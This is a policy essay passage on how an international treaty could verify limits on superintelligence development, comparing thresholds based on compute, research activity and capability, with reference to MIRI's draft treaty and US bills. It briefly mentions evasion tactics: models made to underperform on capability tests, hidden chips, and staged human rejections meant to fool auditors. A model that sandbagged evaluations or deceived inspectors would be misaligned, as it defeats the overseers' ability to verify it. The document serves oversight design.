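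Katzke and Futerman partly agree with the critics. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence because they expect a project to build it to stand out from ordinary AI work. That was more plausible when they wrote in December 2024 than it is today, because companies now sell the same models they use to speed up their research.

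They also argue that verification need not be perfect. In their view a race would be so dangerous that each state would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if it expected the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

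10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above 11 percent. States with these preferences would hardly need inspectors.

If holding back alone means losing one's independence, so that its payoff is −50 instead of 0, *p* has to be above 86 percent. Suppose a state starts with even odds that its rival is complying, and the test wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant projects. If the test catches 90 percent of violations, a clean result raises the state's confidence to about 90 percent, and it can hold back. If the test catches only half of them, a clean result raises its confidence to about 66 percent, and it races. The test would have to catch at least 85 percent of violations for a single clean result to let the state hold back.

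Nobody can look these values up. Two governments could agree on every error rate and still disagree about whether being left behind is worth 0 or −50, much as Washington and Moscow disagreed about whether to have three inspections or seven.

### Trials before a treaty

Daley proposes that the two sides try out the tests together before either commits to a position. Government agencies, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists would find out what a method can detect, what sensitive information it exposes and how quickly it gives warning. They could begin with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. They could also compare inspection arrangements. According to AMC Insights (2026), how well inspections deter cheating depends partly on how much access inspectors get, whether they come from the rival or a third party, and whether visits are automatic or on request.

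The nuclear test ban talks are an encouraging precedent for agreeing on the science. In the summer of 1958, Soviet and Western experts met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Burr and Montford write that the experts' report made it easier for the United States to join a pause in testing that autumn. But the experts left open who would staff the posts and how the international body would decide when to inspect. New American data then seemed to show that the experts had been too optimistic. That conclusion turned out to be wrong, but it still set back the talks.

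Later progress in seismology did not settle the matter either. One complaint in the Congressional Record for 1973 was that the American position on inspections had not changed in ten years, despite enormous advances in detecting explosions from a distance. Another group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of testing and revision.

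In a useful trial, one side would prepare some models that are above the line but hide their ability, mix them with ordinary ones, and see which the other side's testers flag. To show with 95 percent confidence that a test catches at least 90 percent of hidden violators, the testers would have to catch 29 out of 29, or 45 out of 46 if they missed one. Two governments could run a trial of that size, but the result would hold only for the kinds of concealment they tried, and each would probably keep its best methods secret.

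The false-alarm rate is harder to establish. In the example, a rate of 0.17 percent would produce about one false alarm a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below that level, testers would need about 1,760 independent tests of harmless systems without a false alarm. The world does not have that many advanced AI projects, so governments would have to sign the treaty without knowing whether the test was that accurate.

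## Should a treaty draw its line at capability, computing power or research activity?

A state can cheat on a capability test by making its model underperform. A treaty could instead limit computing power, which inspectors can check by counting chips and reading electricity meters. It could also restrict research activity, meaning the work that people and AI systems do to build better models.

| | Computing power | Research activity | Capability |
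|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors observe | Chips, electricity and the size of training runs | Who or what does the research, and on which subjects | What a model can do |
| When it gives warning | Before a model exists | While the next model is in development | Late in training, or after a model exists |
| Easiest ways to evade it | Better algorithms, longer reasoning at run time, hidden chips | Small secret teams, or staff who approve whatever the AI proposes | Deliberately low scores, later improvements, a hidden model |
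| Secrets at risk | Location and size of data centres, including military ones | Research ideas, staff and plans | The strongest models and their weaknesses |

### A limit on computing power

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a full treaty text based mainly on computing power. It was published by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of human extinction from AI. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence, possibly lasting decades. Because the treaty is meant to prevent extinction and not just dominance, its limits may be stricter than a treaty between rivals would need.

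The limits count floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform during training:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a state must report the run in advance, let the treaty's technical staff review the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.
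- For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, nobody may add more than 10²³ operations of further training.

The top limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computing power, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Many of those models are public, so no treaty could stop people from using them, but the fourth rule would stop large improvements to them.

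A second set of rules covers the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit of 10²² operations and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

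Treaty designers would prefer to limit what models can do, but they also want to prevent dangerous models from being created, and nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors, which requires much more intrusive checks. Arms control offers a precedent for limiting a measurable proxy for the danger. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which hindered the development of larger warheads.

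Under the MIRI text, the technical staff could still test the capabilities of models trained within the limits, and lower the limits if those models turned out more capable than expected.

### How better algorithms and longer reasoning weaken the limit

A limit on computing power works only as long as a given amount of computation produces a model of roughly the same ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls threefold each year. Sixteen H100s would need two years to train a model at the 10²⁴ limit. At that rate of progress, they could train an equally capable model in eight months after one year, in 81 days after two years, and in 27 days after three. The limit is meant to make such training impractical on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor, but by then it would take less than a month.

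Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. The limit would also become ineffective sooner if AI research were automated, which is the situation that worries a rival most. If automation made algorithms improve two and a half times as fast, the fall from two years to 27 days would take about 14 months instead of three years.

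A treaty can lower its computing limits as training becomes more efficient, if its rules allow quick changes. In the MIRI text, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. In contrast, an American bill from 2025 covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that a new definition would need the approval of Congress. If training efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and the bill would no longer cover it.

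Training limits also don't cover the computing a model uses when it answers a question. A model that reasons ten times as long about each problem uses ten times the computing and may solve problems it would otherwise fail, without any extra training. A state could also run more copies of the same model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning models are an early sign of trouble for their approach, though they thought the agreement would probably be sufficient if states adopted it soon.

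Their judgement relied partly on the state of AI in August 2025, when existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. That is no longer true, since METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. A ban on large training runs would not stop today's models from being used to design experiments and write research code. To prevent that, inspectors would have to check what the chips running the models were doing, which the MIRI text describes as much harder than noticing that someone is training a new model.

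Restricting hardware could help a little. With 2025 algorithms, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. But slow cables wouldn't stop research agents from working on a finished model's successor, and the difference in required connection speed could shrink as training methods change.

### Restricting the research itself

Because better algorithms would defeat a limit on computing power, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. The restrictions would cover better methods for training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, the design of more efficient AI chips, and advances in chip manufacturing. A technical office would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

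To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Witnesses who reported violations could get asylum. Inspectors would also compare the code for medium-sized training runs with a list of approved methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

Monitoring AI research would be hopeless if millions of people could do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to building the strongest models. Intelligence agencies could plausibly follow a group of that size. They would probably miss a handful of people working on an unusual idea with ordinary computers, a limitation acknowledged in the MIRI text.

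The small number of researchers helps inspectors only while people do the research. A state that can run 5,000 copies of a capable model could replace its best-known researchers with them and still let inspectors interview those researchers every month. The inspectors would then need the copies' logs, and therefore access to the chips. This form of research control and the limit on computing therefore depend on each other, though the limit on computing is slightly more dependent.

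### The dispute over fully autonomous research

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a narrower line at fully autonomous AI research, while still letting companies use AI to assist researchers. They think sabotage would clearly be warranted if a rival had a huge number of AIs engineering the next generation of AI by themselves.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis had already objected to such a line. A government that waits until a rival deploys automated researchers is reacting as late as it can, and the research might move too fast to detect and respond to. Abecassis also expects AI's contribution to grow smoothly, so a state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A government also needs access to a rival's project to see whether it has crossed the line, but is supposed to win that access by threatening to punish a crossing it can't see. Abecassis would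 draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months to years between fully autonomous research and superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. If that proves wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested this. Delaney calls self-improvement a "fuzzy and continuous" line and offers a similar example. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

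The argument for ambiguity is convincing for deterrence, where a general can decide after an attack whether it was serious enough to warrant a response. It is much less convincing for a treaty, because an inspector has to report whether a project broke a rule, and both governments have to accept the answer. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable", but courts decide what those words mean, and no court can do that for two nuclear powers.

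The dispute over timing is harder to settle because it depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. A dangerous phase of only six weeks could begin and end between two of the hypothetical treaty's tests.

"Fully autonomous" is also a difficult condition to apply. OpenAI sorted its agents' research work into the six phases of an Epoch AI taxonomy: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning was still a very small part of their output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

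On a strict reading, a project could stay below the line forever. Suppose its directors meet for ten minutes every Monday to choose one of ten research plans written by AI, and AI systems do all the work for the rest of the week. People still set the priorities, but they barely slow the research, so a rival would have nearly as much to fear from this project as from one with no people at all.

Drafters could instead ask whether research would continue at the same pace without people. That is a better definition but a bad test, because inspectors would have to ask the project to run its research without people, which the treaty forbids. They could look for indirect evidence, such as how often people reject or change the AI's plans.

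### Measuring the danger itself

A capability line avoids these problems because it applies however a project built its model. If a small team finds an algorithm that needs a hundredth of the usual computing power, its model may fall below every limit on training but will still succeed at the test tasks. Conversely, a data centre that serves an old chatbot to millions of customers may use enormous amounts of computing power without coming near the capability line.

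The drawback is that inspectors need a model to test. Once a model exists, the state can copy it to another site, a spy can steal it, and its owner may already have used it to help develop its successor. Inspectors could gain some time by testing checkpoints, the copies that a project saves during training. Under the MIRI text, the technical body can demand checkpoints and pause a run if they show worrying abilities.

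A checkpoint that passes testing is only partly reassuring, because later training and better tools can add abilities. Abecassis notes in the MIRI essay that developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws. Testing also faces the same problems of error and secrecy as any inspection of a rival's best model.

Another weakness of a capability line is that a developer can restrict work on one model and use more chips on others. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 because of the model's possible hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that over the following week the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall.

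These percentages imply that the other models used almost three times as many chips as Astra-class models before the restriction. If Astra-class models used 100 chips then, the others used about 293. Afterwards, Astra-class models used about 41 and the others about 343, so the total fell by roughly 2 percent, from 393 to 384. If OpenAI had kept the other models' chip use unchanged, the total would have fallen by 15 percent.

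The data cover one week, one company and one kind of training, and they do not show whether the work on other models was as valuable. Researchers might have used the chips on unimportant work to avoid leaving them idle. But OpenAI interprets the pattern as substitution and expects computing power to shift to other uses whenever new controls take effect. A treaty that stopped work on one dangerous model could therefore leave a project doing almost as much research as before, using the freed chips on a different model.

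### What lawmakers would count as self-improvement

A treaty that restricts self-improvement has to define it, and American lawmakers have started trying to. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban would apply when a programming agent improves the software that trains models, or when it runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica distinguishes a single limited improvement from an improvement to the process of finding more. The distinction is useful, but an agent that speeds up experiments makes both kinds of improvement.

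The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would require reporting but set no limit. It is a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, would monitor how AI systems autonomously research and develop later models, according to the Office of Congressman George Whitesides. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* says developers would have to disclose their metrics and methods and estimate how much their systems work unsupervised. These disclosures are part of agreements on testing before deployment, so a company might not have to make them for a model it kept for its own research.

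Congressman Ro Khanna would go much further. His planned bill, described in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties. A criminal law needs an especially clear definition, because researchers have to know which experiments would be crimes.

The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors announced on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), leaves the definition to a regulator, CAISI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that CAISI could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The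 bill therefore allows all three kinds of line but sets no number for any of them. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long.

Other proposals focus on harm and hardly address the pace of research. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required companies to report events such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. The definition of such an event in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) does not include self-improvement. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), that risk would have to come from a biological weapon,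 a cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A company could double the pace of its research without meeting any of these conditions, although Anthropic's own safety policy treats such a doubling as a threshold.

OpenAI wants the law to require public tracking of self-improvement, which would need agreed metrics. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticizing a proposed federal framework, warns that these metrics do not exist yet and would take years to build. Companies already publish some relevant figures, but they are not required to measure the same things.

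American definitions would also need changes before a treaty could use them. One federal draft, the Great American AI Act, covers only developers with revenue above $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That threshold would exclude a secret government laboratory, which has no revenue.

### A design in three stages

The three kinds of line fail in different ways, so a treaty could use them in sequence. Computing power would determine which projects have to declare themselves, a capability test would determine which of those get closer attention, and an audit of research practice would determine whether a project has to stop. The figures below are illustrative.

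**Declaration.** A project must declare itself if it uses more than 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The count includes training, experiments and research agents, so a project can't avoid declaring by moving work from training to run time. About 2,600 H100s running at half their capacity would reach this threshold. By the MIRI estimates, inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding a site of that size. If the treaty cut the threshold to a third of its previous level each year to keep up with better algorithms, about 870 chips would reach it after one year and 290 after two, so undeclared projects would soon be much harder to find.

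Suppose 100 projects declare themselves, and each one's strongest model takes a test of sealed AI research tasks. The cut-off is deliberately low, and 20 projects score above it. Most of those 20 are probably harmless, but the only immediate consequences are an audit and a temporary freeze on the amount of computing they use for research.

The test saves a lot of work. Auditing all 100 projects as thoroughly as METR assessed Anthropic would occupy about 60 people for a year, while auditing 20 would occupy about 12 people. Few organizations could find 60 people with the right skills whom both governments trusted.

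Auditors choose 50 recent experiments at random and trace each one from idea to result. They establish who proposed it, who designed and ran it, who judged the outcome, and how long people spent on each decision. Suppose people approved 199 of the AI's last 200 proposals and spent less than a minute on most of them. The auditors would then have good reason to treat the project's research as autonomous, even though people are formally in charge. A state could tell its staff to reject some proposals for show, so the auditors would also check whether those rejections changed what the chips ran next.

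If a project fails the audit, the halt has to cover research computing across all its models. OpenAI's experience suggests that stopping only the model that failed would mostly move the work to the project's other models. The project could still serve customers with its existing models, though inspectors would need to make sure that its own research team wasn't using that service.

A two-week test followed by an eleven-week audit takes about three months, long enough for a project working at twice the old pace to make as much progress as it once made in six. The freeze on research computing would limit this progress but not stop it, since better algorithms let a project do more with the same chips.

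A sequence also gives a violator several chances to escape detection. A project that keeps its computing just below the trigger, or its test score just below the cut-off, never reaches the audit. Inspectors could audit a random 10 of the 80 low-scoring projects, but they would catch only one in eight of the violators in that group. They would also need the right to skip the earlier stages when a witness or an unexplained electricity bill made them suspicious.

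The MIRI text allows up to 20 such inspections a year on each country's territory and gives the country 24 hours to open the site. But the executive council has to approve each one by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. In a treaty between those two rivals, each would need the right to order at least a few inspections without the other's consent.
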